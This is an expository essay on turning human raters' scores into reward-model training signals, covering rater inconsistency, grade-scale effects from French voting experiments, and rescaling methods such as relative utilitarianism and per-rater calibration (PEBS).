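No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-duplicates and found seven pairs. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. But in four of the pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a gap may be correct. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, according to the one researcher who classified them. On those pairs, 71% of raters' scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

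The three pairs behave quite differently:

| Request | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

A score can be treated as the sum of the rater's view, an effect of the wording that is common to all raters, and chance variation. Averaging divides the chance variation by the square root of the number of raters, so if its standard deviation is 20 points, it typically moves the mean by about 9 points with five raters and 2 points with a hundred. Chance variation alone may explain the results for the app question, where individual scores swung widely but the means hardly differed. The 15-point drop on the reactor question would remain however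 many people answered. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because one version asks how to increase reactivity "ignoring alarms" and the other asks how to "maximize reactor power output". The second sounds more like ordinary engineering, although it also asks how to suppress automatic shutdown.

### Removing inconsistent raters

An obvious remedy is to drop the unreliable raters. To see what this would do, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

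inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance of equally many of that rater's scores, drawn at random).

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract wrongly describes this gap as a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings caused by filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by half as much, about 6.6 points.

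The paper also simulates majority votes among five raters, with 50 as the threshold for calling a prompt harmful. Drawing the five from the consistent half of raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, compared with drawing them from everybody, and drawing them from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Keeping only the consistent raters therefore changed 11.3% of labels, which is a large effect for a safety filter. The paper's headline figure is that filtering changes 18.6% of labels, which seems to match only the two counts added together.

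A more serious problem is that the ratio never compares two ratings of the same prompt. Li and colleagues built their dataset from prompts written at graded levels of harm, so prompts on a single theme can range from mild to severe. Consider a rater who scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with their severity, and would repeat every score next week. The variance of these scores is 800. If the rater's scores across the whole dataset have the same variance, the ratio is 1, which supposedly indicates weak preferences. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 80, regardless of severity, gets 0, the best possible ratio. This might also explain why the "consistent" raters seem stricter, since a person who condemns whole topics will give high scores to the mild prompts within them.

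Removing the less consistent raters improves measurement if they are guessing, but it discards a point of view if they are lenient people who judge case by case. The published results don't show which is true. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predict a rater's inconsistency, so filtering would probably not remove any one demographic group. But it could still remove people who share a standard despite having different backgrounds. Some leniency is clearly systematic, since Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, although personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variance.

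Removing raters can easily change which answer comes out best. In the example with five raters, dropping the two type Y raters leaves totals of 9 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so A replaces C as the best answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering on their measure produces a better reward model. It would be much fairer to exclude people based on how they rate repeated items, because a rater who is merely lenient would pass.

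### How the available grades change the scores

Even a rater with a settled view has to turn it into a number, and the numbers available affect the result. The best evidence comes from French polling stations, where volunteers tried score ballots, a method called evaluative voting, after casting their official votes in presidential elections.

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the 2012 French presidential election, voters in one town graded the candidates 0, 1 or 2, while voters in another used −1, 0 or 1. The second scale is the first with 1 subtracted. After the researchers added the 1 back and weighted the samples to match the national vote, the average grade was 0.82 on the scale with −1 and 0.56 on the other. Marine Le Pen ranked eighth of ten candidates on the scale with −1 and fifth on the other. Blanks explain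 part of the difference, because they counted as 0, which was the middle grade on one scale and the lowest on the other. But they cannot explain why little-known candidates also received more top grades on the scale with −1.

The 2017 experiment removed this flaw. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, counted a blank as the lowest grade on every ballot and gave out the different ballots at random within the same polling stations. These are some of the mean grades from Strasbourg:

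| Candidate | Scale 0, 1, 2 | Scale −1, 0, 1, with 1 added back |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Benoît Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| François Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Hamon overtook Mélenchon for first place, and Dupont-Aignan, a minor candidate, overtook Fillon, a major one. The change of winner may be due to chance, since each version had only about 250 ballots and Mélenchon came first on both four-grade scales that the researchers also tried. The minor candidates' gains are less likely to be due to chance, since all six gained significantly on the three-grade scale and five did on the four-grade scale.

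The explanation seems to be that people read a negative grade as active condemnation. A voter who knows little about Cheminade will readily give him the lowest grade when it is 0, but hesitates when it is −1. Le Pen's opponents gave her the lowest grade whatever its number. Something similar could happen with chatbot answers, because a rater who cannot follow a mathematical proof is in much the same position as a voter who has barely heard of a candidate. Relabelling a scale of 1 to 5 as −2 to 2 might therefore raise the proof's score relative to answers that people actively dislike. This is a conjecture, but a developer could easily test it.

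The number of grades mattered less. Baujard and colleagues compared scales of 0 to 3 and 0 to 5 in Hérouville, near Caen, and the major candidates' mean grades were much the same once divided by the top grade. But 84% of voters used the full range of the shorter scale and only 65% used the full range of the longer one, because many would not give anybody the top grade. Rescaling tries to correct such differences in how raters use a scale. Very long scales may also lead to mistakes. In 2012, Baujard and colleagues found that 8.9% of voters with a 21-grade ballot contradicted their own approval ballot on the order of at least one pair of candidates, compared with under 4% of those with three grades.

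### Equal steps on the form, unequal steps in utility

Adding scores requires equal steps between grades, and the Hérouville data offer limited support for that assumption. If voters space their grades evenly, the share of grades in the upper half should be the same on any scale with an even number of grades, and it was about the same for nearly every candidate. For example, 48% of voters approved of Emmanuel Macron, 48% gave him a 2 or 3 on the four-grade scale, and 51% gave him a 3, 4 or 5 on the six-grade scale. Voters apparently place the middle consistently across scales, but the steps within each half could still be unequal.

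Unequal steps can reverse the order of two means. In the example, the rounded star ratings were as follows:

- A: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, with a mean of 3.4
- B: 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, with a mean of 3.6

A developer who sees only these stars does not know the utilities behind them. If every step between grades is worth the same, B is better. But if raters reserve five stars for something exceptional, so that the step from 4 to 5 is worth twice as much as any other, the five grades stand for utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A's mean is then (6 + 6 + 6 + 1 + 1)/5 = 4, while B's stays at 3.6, so A is better even though the ratings are the same.

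A much smaller departure from equal steps would also reverse the order. If the step from 4 to 5 is worth s and every other step is worth 1, A's total is 3(4 + s) + 2 = 14 + 3s and B's is 18, so A scores higher whenever s is above 4/3. The order of two means holds however the steps are spaced only if one answer has at least as many ratings as the other at or above each grade. That condition fails here because A has more fives but B has more ratings of 3 or higher.

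The lottery method can measure the steps between ratings. The developer asks a rater to choose between a guaranteed four-star answer and a coin flip between a three-star and a five-star answer. If the steps are equal, the rater should be indifferent. If the top step is worth twice as much as the one below it, the rater should prefer the coin flip, and would be indifferent only if the chance of the five-star answer fell to 1/3.

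### Checks on a rating task

A developer can look for most of these failures while collecting ratings. The checks below adapt the advice of Ghafouri and colleagues:

| Check | How to run it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Show each rater 5–8% of their items again, at least 20 items later | The same person's two scores are far apart. Gaps mainly on greetings and simple facts suggest non-attitudes; gaps on every kind of item suggest a careless rater. |
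| Reordered items | Show the same answers in a different order | An answer's mean rises when it comes first, or when it follows a bad one. |
| Reworded questions | Give different wordings or grade labels to raters chosen at random | The mean differs between versions by more than chance would explain. |

Repeating items adds little to the cost of a rating task: at 50 cents a rating, 500 repeats in a task of 10,000 ratings add $250 to a bill of $5,000. But judging an individual rater takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, and even attentive people sometimes give different ratings to the same item. For a five-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating a difference of one point as normal and three or more as a failure. They also describe a better approach: measure how much raters vary on items with an obvious answer and set the limit from that.

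None of these checks shows whether raters understand the question in the same way. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will give the same scores when asked again. The data will then show two groups who agree on most items but split on the same few, such as a thorough but cold reply to someone who is grieving. The developer can interview some of the raters, or replace the question with separate ones about accuracy and tone. If the groups then agree on both, they were probably answering different questions before. They may still disagree about how much accuracy and tone should count, which would be a real difference in preferences that better wording cannot remove.

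## Rescaling scores to a common range

Raters with settled views may still use a scale in different ways. One person scores nearly everything between 60 and 80 out of 100, while another goes from 5 to 95. If a developer adds their scores, the person with the wider range has far more influence over which answer wins. Rescaling shifts and stretches each rater's scores so that all raters use the same range or spread. This makes their influence more equal, but whether it brings the result closer to total utility depends on why their ranges differed.

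### The main procedures

The simplest procedure sets each rater's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1:

s′ = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Relative utilitarianism does this to utilities and then adds them. Standardisation instead subtracts the rater's mean score and divides by the standard deviation of their scores:

z = (s − mean) / (standard deviation).

Both procedures only shift and scale a rater's scores, so an answer that was two thirds of the way from the rater's lowest score to their highest remains two thirds of the way between them.

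Percentile mapping changes the spacing too. It replaces each score x with its position among all the scores that the rater has given:

p(x) = (share of the rater's scores below x) + ½ × (share equal to x).

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ReasonEdit* to train a reward model that judges AI-written critiques of edited images. Four raters scored each critique on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the four percentiles and converted the average into a reward with the inverse of the normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. They chose percentiles over standardisation because the raw scores were not normally distributed, and they report slightly better results in tests that held out one rater at a time. Suppose a generous rater gives five stars to half the items they rate, and a strict rater to one in ten. A five from the generous rater becomes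 0.75 and a five from the strict one becomes 0.95. This correction makes sense if both raters saw equally good items, but if the "generous" rater merely saw better ones, it penalises good answers for being rated alongside other good answers.

A developer can allow for this by fitting a slope α and an offset β for each rater:

s = α × r + β + error.

Here r is an estimate of the answer's quality shared by all raters, such as a reward model's score. The developer computes (s − β)/α to put a rater's score back on the common scale. A rater who happened to see poor answers no longer looks strict, because r was also low for those answers.

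However, the fit assumes that raters roughly agree about which answers are better. If r is the mean utilities from the five-rater example (1.8 for A, 3.6 for B and 4 for C), the best-fitting slope is about 4.2 for a type Y rater and −1.1 for a type X rater. Dividing by a negative slope would reverse the type X raters' preferences. A slope therefore reflects how far a rater agrees with the group as well as how they use the scale.

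If the five raters honestly write down their utilities as scores (3, 2, 0 for type X and 0, 6, 10 for type Y), the other three procedures give these totals:

| Procedure | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 9 | 18 | 20 | C |
| Lowest to 0, highest to 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 2 | B |
| Standardisation | 0.61 | 1.13 | −1.74 | B |
| Percentiles | 2.83 | 2.5 | 2.17 | A |

Rescaling to 0–1 selects B, as random approval thresholds did. Dividing by a range of 3 for type X and 10 for type Y more than triples the weight of each type X preference relative to a type Y preference. Standardisation has nearly the same effect. Percentile mapping selects A, the answer with the lowest total utility. When raters score the same three answers without ties, their percentiles are always 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, however close or distant the answers are in utility. Adding these percentiles is equivalent to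 a Borda count. Percentiles taken over thousands of items preserve more information, since the gap between two answers then depends on how many of the rater's other items fall between them.

### Which answers set the range

Now add a fourth answer, D, which type X raters value at −7 and type Y raters at 0. It might be a reply that insults people like the type X raters and merely bores everyone else. Rescaled to 0–1, the utilities become:

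| Answer | Each type X rater | Each type Y rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 | 4.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C and D could not have won. D has widened the type X raters' range from 3 to 10, so their preference for B over C has fallen from two thirds of their range to a fifth.

The rescaled totals now match the order by total utility, but only because D happens to make the two ranges equal. If type X raters valued D at −4, B would still win, and C would overtake it only if they valued D below −4.5. If they valued D at −17, their range would be twice that of the type Y raters, and rescaling would give their preferences half the weight it should. Standardisation also changes the winner from B to C when D is added. Percentile mapping produces a tie between A and B.

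Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, illustrate the same effect with an example from David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, rescaling gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1. If the rescaling also includes possible outcomes in which each of the other four children dies instead, one extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each child's range, and y easily gets the higher total. Rescaling may therefore need to include outcomes that nobody can choose to show how much is at stake between those that people can choose.

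Peitler and Schlag distinguish two forms of relative utilitarianism. One rescales people's utilities over the menu (the options on offer), and the other rescales them over every possible option. They show that each form is the only rule that meets a certain set of axioms. Both sets require the planner to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike. Rescaling over the menu lets the planner ignore what people think of unavailable options, but removing an option from the menu can reverse the planner's ranking of those that remain. Rescaling over every possible option avoids these reversals, but the planner must know what people think of unavailable options.

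A developer can rescale scores per prompt or per rater. If a rater scores two cake recipes 70 and 72, and two replies about a drug overdose 5 and 95, rescaling per prompt turns both pairs into 0 and 1. The small difference between the recipes then counts as much as the large difference between the overdose replies. When every prompt has only two answers, rescaling per prompt preserves which answer the rater preferred but not by how much, so the scores hold no more information than comparisons would.

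Rescaling per rater keeps the 2-point gap small and the 90-point gap large, which is usually what a developer wants. But raters see different prompts, and a rater who never sees a dangerous reply, only competent answers to dull questions, has no reason to use the bottom of the scale. Rescaling then stretches that rater's mild preferences to fill the whole range. The obvious remedy is to show every rater the same few anchor answers, including an excellent one and a terrible one like D, and to set each rater's range from those.

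Anchors also protect against slips. Suppose a rater gives 99 scores spread evenly between 40 and 60 and then clicks 0 by mistake. The range of their scores triples, so after rescaling to 0–1 their preferences count for only a third as much as before. Standardisation is more robust than rescaling by range, because the same slip raises the standard deviation from about 5.8 to 7.6 and reduces the rater's weight by about a quarter.

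Standardisation has a different weakness, since adding a copy of an existing answer shifts the mean and standard deviation even though it tells the developer nothing new. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a post about an agent unsure which of several utility functions to maximise, raises this problem for another method that uses the average option. It suggests a "random dictator" baseline instead. A person picked at random chooses their favourite option, and each person's baseline is the utility they would expect from this lottery. The method then divides each person's utilities by the gap between the utility of their best option and their baseline. Adding copies no longer affects the scaling, and neither does adding an option like D that nobody would choose.

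In the example, the random dictator picks A with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5. A type X rater expects 1.8 and could get at most 3, a gap of 1.2. A type Y rater expects 4 and could get at most 10, a gap of 6. Dividing each rater's scores by their gap gives totals of 7.5 for A, 7 for B and 3.3 for C, so A wins. The post attributes this to a double advantage for the majority. There are more type X raters, and because they would probably get their favourite anyway, their gap is small and each of them counts for more. This double advantage seems worse than the problem the rescaling solves.

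### The case for giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism has a stronger justification than convenience. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it by weakening the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the social ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how people rank those two. They argue that anyone who wants to compare people's preferences has to violate this condition, because an observer can't tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x without knowing how both people compare x and y with other things.

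Dhillon and Mertens keep a much weaker requirement, that the social ranking should not depend on people's views of redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if everybody regards it as equivalent to the same lottery over the others. In the example, an answer that type X raters value at 1.5 and type Y raters at 5 would be redundant, because everybody finds it as good as a coin flip between A and C. Adding it changes nobody's range. D is not redundant, since no lottery over A, B and C is as bad as D for a type X rater, so the axiom allows D to affect the result. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with equal treatment of everyone, a weak requirement that society should respond positively to people's preferences, and continuity.

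Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by a simpler route. They imagine a planner who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and always respects unanimous preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. To find the weights, Börgers and Choo ask at what rate the planner would trade one person's chance of getting their best outcome rather than their worst against another person's chance of the same. They impose three axioms on this rate:

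- Separability: the rate between two people depends on those two people's preferences and nobody else's. The planner cannot give someone extra weight for belonging to a minority.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when a person changes their view of a redundant alternative. A chain of such small changes can turn one set of preferences into a completely different one, so a person's weight cannot depend on what they prefer. The planner cannot count people for less because they have bad taste.
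- Anonymity: if two people exchanged preferences, they would also exchange their places in the trade.

The axioms force the planner to trade everybody's chances one for one, which is relative utilitarianism.

The theorem requires at least three people, and its proof uses more than six alternatives per person. It also excludes cases where two people have identical preferences, so it does not cover the example, in which three raters agree exactly. Peitler and Schlag's theorems do allow identical preferences. More importantly, Börgers and Choo describe what a planner's choices would reveal and explicitly set aside whether their axioms are morally plausible. Someone who rejects separability because minorities deserve protection has no reason to accept the conclusion.

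The economist Maskin (2022) also finds Arrow's condition too strict, partly because it stops a voting rule from taking into account how strong people's preferences are, but he weakens it differently. His version, together with Arrow's other conditions and a few more, leads to the Borda count. In the example, the Borda count selects A and relative utilitarianism selects B, so how a theorist relaxes one axiom can decide the winner. Relative utilitarianism at least uses the distances between a rater's scores, not just the number of answers ranked in between. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* gives a more practical argument for relaxing the condition by showing that, in several settings, knowing what people think of further alternatives improves estimates of which of two options has the higher social welfare.

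The obvious objection to relative utilitarianism is that it gives the same weight to people who care a little and people who care a lot. Suppose the three type X raters valued the answers at 0.03, 0.02 and 0. Rescaling would produce the same totals as before and choose B. B's total utility would be about 12 and C's would be 20, so the group would lose 40% of the utility it could have had. If those three raters were indifferent, they would drop out of the calculation and C would win. A tiny preference therefore gives a rater full influence, even if it comes from a careless click.

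Defenders of rescaling can reply that equal influence is a fair standard in itself. Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares rescaling to giving each voter one vote and an equal say, and observes that without it the outcome favours whoever has the most magnified utilities. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, are more explicit about the moral assumption. Under their central axiom, if two people disagree about two lotteries, their preferences are equally strong on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then society should be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not" and, like Robbins, regard it as an ethical postulate rather than an empirical finding.

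Rescaling scores to a common range is a defensible way to divide influence among people whose utilities nobody can observe, but it does not make the rescaled total a measure of utility. A developer who relies on it is adopting a fairness rule, much as a country can give every adult one vote without believing that every adult has an equal stake in the result.

Aziz also offers a justification that avoids comparing people. If each person's utility is measured from 0 at their worst outcome, and an outcome reaches 80% of the highest possible rescaled total, then no other outcome can give everybody at least 1.25 times as much utility and somebody more than that. This holds whatever unit each person's utility is in. But the guarantee is weak. In the example, it cannot help to choose between A, B and C, because switching from any one of them to another makes somebody worse off.

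### Why scores cannot reveal who cares more

Imagine that one rater scores three answers 20, 50 and 80, and another scores them 45, 50 and 55. The first may care six times as much about the choice. Or both may care equally, and the second may simply dislike extreme scores. A simple model makes the problem precise. Suppose that each rater's score is

s = a × u + b,

where u is the rater's utility and a and b describe how they use the scale. Doubling u and halving a leaves every score unchanged. Scores therefore depend only on the product of the two, and no number of additional ratings from the same person can separate them. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

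Raw totals are correct if every rater has the same a, while totals rescaled to 0–1 are correct if the utility difference between best and worst answers is the same for every rater. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and a developer who picks the wrong one gets a bias that adding raters does not remove.

A compromise is to rescale the scores partially. Suppose that a rater's range is their strength of feeling multiplied by their habit of using the scale, and that the logarithms of both vary independently across raters and follow bell curves. If strength of feeling accounts for a share ρ of the variation in the logarithm of the range, the best estimate of a rater's strength of feeling is proportional to their observed range raised to the power ρ. The developer leaves the scores alone if ρ = 1 and rescales them fully if ρ = 0. With ranges of 3 and 10, C beats B only if ρ is above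 about 0.76, which means that roughly three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of the range would have to reflect how much raters care.

We can't infer ρ from the scores either. Showing raters the same item twice separates random error from stable differences, but it can't distinguish a habit of avoiding extremes from a lack of interest, since both are stable. Anchor answers help only if the gap between the best and worst anchors matters equally to everyone, which is fairly plausible for factual errors but much less so for an insult aimed at one group. Asking raters what they would pay provides evidence from outside the scale, but their answers also depend on their wealth.

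### PEBS: a slope and offset for each rater

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper, is the most detailed recent attempt to correct for how raters use the scale. Its method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, leaves the reward model unchanged and learns to translate the model's rewards into each rater's scores.

To rescale the PRISM scores for chatbot replies, Raj first trained a single reward model, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, on everyone's pooled comparisons. For each of the 1,394 raters with at least six scores, he then found the slope α and offset β that best predict the rater's scores from the model's rewards. A rater with a slope of 12 raises their score by 12 points for each extra unit of reward.

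With only six scores, such a fit is unreliable, so PEBS pulls it towards the average rater. It estimates how much slopes truly vary between raters by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. Call the result τ², and let V be the sampling variance of one rater's slope. The final slope is

ω × (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) × (average slope), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

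Suppose the average slope is 8 and a rater's own fitted slope is 12. If τ² and V are equal, ω is 1/2 and the final slope is 10. With four times as many similar ratings, V falls to a quarter, ω rises to 0.8 and the final slope is 11.2. PEBS treats the offsets the same way.

Raj tested the predictions on scores that he had held out from the fitting:

| Method on PRISM | Typical prediction error (points out of 100) |
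|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate slope and offset with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS cuts the error by 8.58% compared with using one slope and offset for everybody. Most of the improvement comes from fitting each rater separately, and shrinkage contributes 0.4 points. When Raj fitted the method to each rater's earlier scores and tested it on their later ones, the error fell by 7.55%, so raters' scoring habits seem fairly stable over the period PRISM covers. On the PluriHarms ratings of harmful prompts, the error fell by 9.66%.

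Almost all of the gain on PRISM comes from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slopes. Adjusting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards to make them uninformative, because knowing that someone scores generously helps predict their next score whatever the answer. PEBS is thus most successful at correcting each rater's zero point. This correction affects the order of the totals only when different raters see different answers, as they usually do in practice.

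Shrinkage can also make predictions worse for unusual raters. PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, and Raj recommends checking minority raters separately in case those people come disproportionately from under-represented groups. The method needs at least five scores from a new rater to beat the common slope and offset, and with about three it does worse.

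PEBS failed badly with some base models in tests on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers scored for qualities such as coherence. In these tests, the method grouped scores by prompt rather than by rater. With reward models trained to predict coherence, it reduced the error by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the same models to predict verbosity instead, PEBS reduced their error on coherence by about 43%. He suspects that the coherence training interacts with the models' architecture, but the cause remains unclear. On the two datasets with ratings from identifiable people, PEBS helped with all three reward models he tried. Applying it to a new reward model without checking it on held-out scores would still be unwise.

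PEBS also cannot change which answers a rater appears to prefer. If α is positive, α × r + β rises whenever r rises, so each rater's predicted scores put the answers in the same order as the original rewards. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where the model predicted the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs both with and without shrinkage. (One rater of the 1,394 had a slightly negative slope, which made no difference to the result.)

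The same reasoning applies to the whole group. Adding up the predicted scores of a fixed set of raters gives

(sum of slopes) × r + (sum of offsets),

which also rises with r as long as the slopes add up to a positive number. If the pooled reward model ranks A above C, the total of all the individually calibrated scores ranks A above C as well. The damage from pooling happens before PEBS begins. To change which answer wins, a developer would have to adjust the ratings before training the reward model, and the identification problem would return.

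Raj also relabelled comparisons using the corrected rewards and trained new models on the results. He reports that accuracy on people not seen in training rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But if one rater's slope and offset apply to both answers in a pair, the corrected rewards give the pair the same label as the uncorrected ones. The improvement would then come from replacing human labels with the reward model's labels, and calibration would contribute little.

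It is also unclear what the fitted slopes measure. Raj finds that differences between slopes on PRISM come mainly from differences in raters' values, not from noise. This suggests the differences are real, but a low slope could belong to someone who avoids extreme scores, cares little, or disagrees with the reward model about what makes a good answer. The reason doesn't matter for predicting that person's next score, but it is crucial for deciding how much their preferences should count.

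### Rescaling from written explanations

Another approach is to ask raters why they gave a score. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers whether AI-written answers to questions about an article were complete. The workers chose between "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all", listed any missing sentences and explained their choice. For each "missing minor" or "missing major" judgement, GPT-4 used the article, the label and the explanation to assign a score out of 100, following a rubric that deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one.

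Rescaling with GPT-4 helps when raters notice the same fault but label it differently. If two raters both point out that an answer omits the same sentence, and one calls the omission minor while the other calls it major, GPT-4 can give their judgements similar scores. Shifting and stretching the original scores cannot do that, because those scores do not show what the raters noticed.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for 145 judgements with the average scores of three experts who used the same rubric. GPT-4 was off by 8.1 points on average, while a fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0 was off by 10.1. GPT-4's lower average error came from the "missing minor" judgements. It did worse than the fixed conversion on the "missing major" judgements, with an error of 14.4 points against 12.8. The experts often disagreed with each other by 13 to 22 points on the "missing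 major" judgements.

Much of the improvement came from better spacing between the labels. When the researchers replaced each GPT-4 score with the average GPT-4 score for that label, the error was 8.4, almost as low as with the individual explanations. Rescaling hardly changed the agreement between workers, whose rank correlation was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. The researchers did not aim to remove genuine disagreement, but this result means that differences in labelling were not the main reason the workers disagreed. These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well follow the rubric more closely.

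A better model would not change what the method measures. Wadhwa and colleagues assume that the question the workers are judging has a correct answer. This is reasonable for completeness, because the article contains the relevant facts. The same rubric then determines how serious each omission is for everybody. For a question of taste, a developer could write a rubric that gives more points to a rater who explains that a blunt answer would have put them off seeking treatment than to one who found it a little rude. Such explanations contain evidence about how much people care, which scores alone lack. But the developer would have to decide how many points each reason deserves, and raters who write more persuasively might appear to care more.

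## When summed scores track summed utility

Scores alone can't show which raters care more, but their total may still rank the answers correctly. If people on every side of a question feel equally strongly on average, giving some raters too much weight and others too little doesn't change the ranking. But if the people who favour one answer care more than its opponents, the highest total can go to the wrong answer, however many raters the developer hires.

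### How the bias arises

Suppose that all raters are honest and everybody scores every answer. If rater i values answer j at u(i, j), the score that enters the total is

s(i, j) = b(i) × u(i, j) + c(i) + error.

The stretch b(i) combines the rater's own habits with any rescaling by the developer. The offset c(i) raises all of one rater's scores equally, so it can't change the order of the totals, and random errors average out to zero. That leaves the average of b × u, which splits into two parts:

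mean of b × u(j) = mean(b) × mean(u(j)) + cov(b, u(j)).

The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when raters with large stretches tend to value the answer more than other raters do. The first part always ranks the answers by total utility, because mean(b) is the same positive number for every answer, so any reversal must come from the covariance.

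In the example with five raters, rescaling to 0–1 divides type X utilities by 3 and type Y utilities by 10, so b is 1/3 for three raters and 1/10 for two, with a mean of 0.24:

| Answer | Mean utility | Mean stretch × mean utility | Covariance | Mean rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.432 | +0.168 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.6 | 0.864 | −0.224 | 0.64 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.960 | −0.560 | 0.40 |

C would win on the first part alone, but it loses because rescaling compresses utilities most for the two people who like it.

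For any two answers, let d be a rater's utility for the better one minus their utility for the worse one, where "better" means higher in total utility. The scores rank the pair correctly if mean(b) × mean(d) + cov(b, d) is above zero. Dividing by the first term, and writing the covariance as a correlation r times two standard deviations, gives

r × (SD of b / mean of b) × (SD of d / mean of d) > −1.

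For C against B, the left side is −1 × 0.48 × 7.35, or about −3.5, so the order reverses. For B against A, it is −0.91, and B stays just ahead. The last factor is large when two answers are close on average but people disagree sharply about them. If d varies by ten times its mean and the stretches vary by half of theirs, a correlation of −0.2 cancels the better answer's lead. But if every rater prefers the same answer, no set of positive stretches can reverse the order.

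The same formula covers raw scores, with b standing for each rater's habits.

Adding raters reduces the random error but does not change the covariance. With 300 type X raters and 200 type Y raters, the mean rescaled scores are still 0.60, 0.64 and 0.40. Larger panels make the mistake more likely. If a developer draws raters at random from a population with this three-to-two mix, B comes first in about 58% of panels of five, 82% of panels of 100 and 97% of panels of 500. C, which has the highest total utility, comes first in 9% of panels of five and almost never in panels of 100.

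It also helps to write the relation the other way round. Let R be a rater's range, the utility difference between their best and worst answers, and v their score on the 0-to-1 scale. Measuring each person's utility from their worst answer,

mean(u(j)) = mean(R) × mean(v(j)) + cov(R, v(j)).

The rescaled scores are certain to rank the answers correctly if the covariance between range and score is the same for every answer. This happens if everyone has the same range, if range is unrelated to preference, or if everyone gives the same rescaled scores, however much their ranges differ. The last case is why rescaling is fairly safe for arithmetic questions. In the example, the covariances are −1.68 for A, −0.11 for B and +1.68 for C, so the rescaled scores overstate A and understate C.

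### What large populations guarantee

The hope that range and preference are unrelated has a theorem behind it. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, imagines a planner who wants to maximise average utility but sees each person's utilities only with errors, and doesn't know how to convert one person's units into another's. Each person has an unknown intensity, a positive number that multiplies their utilities to put them on the shared scale. The theorem assumes that

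- intensities are independent between people, have an expected value of 1 for everyone, and have limited variance
- errors are independent between people, average zero, have limited variance and are unrelated to intensities
- the mean squared utility of each alternative stays below some limit M².

It makes no assumption about where the utilities themselves come from. Under these conditions, the planner can simply average the observed utilities. The winner's true average utility will be within δ of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − p, if the number of people is at least

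8 × (M² × variance of intensities + variance of errors) / (p × δ²).

In one worked example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, the variance of intensities is 1 and the variance of errors is 5. The planner needs 600,000 people to come within 0.2 of the optimum with 99% probability.

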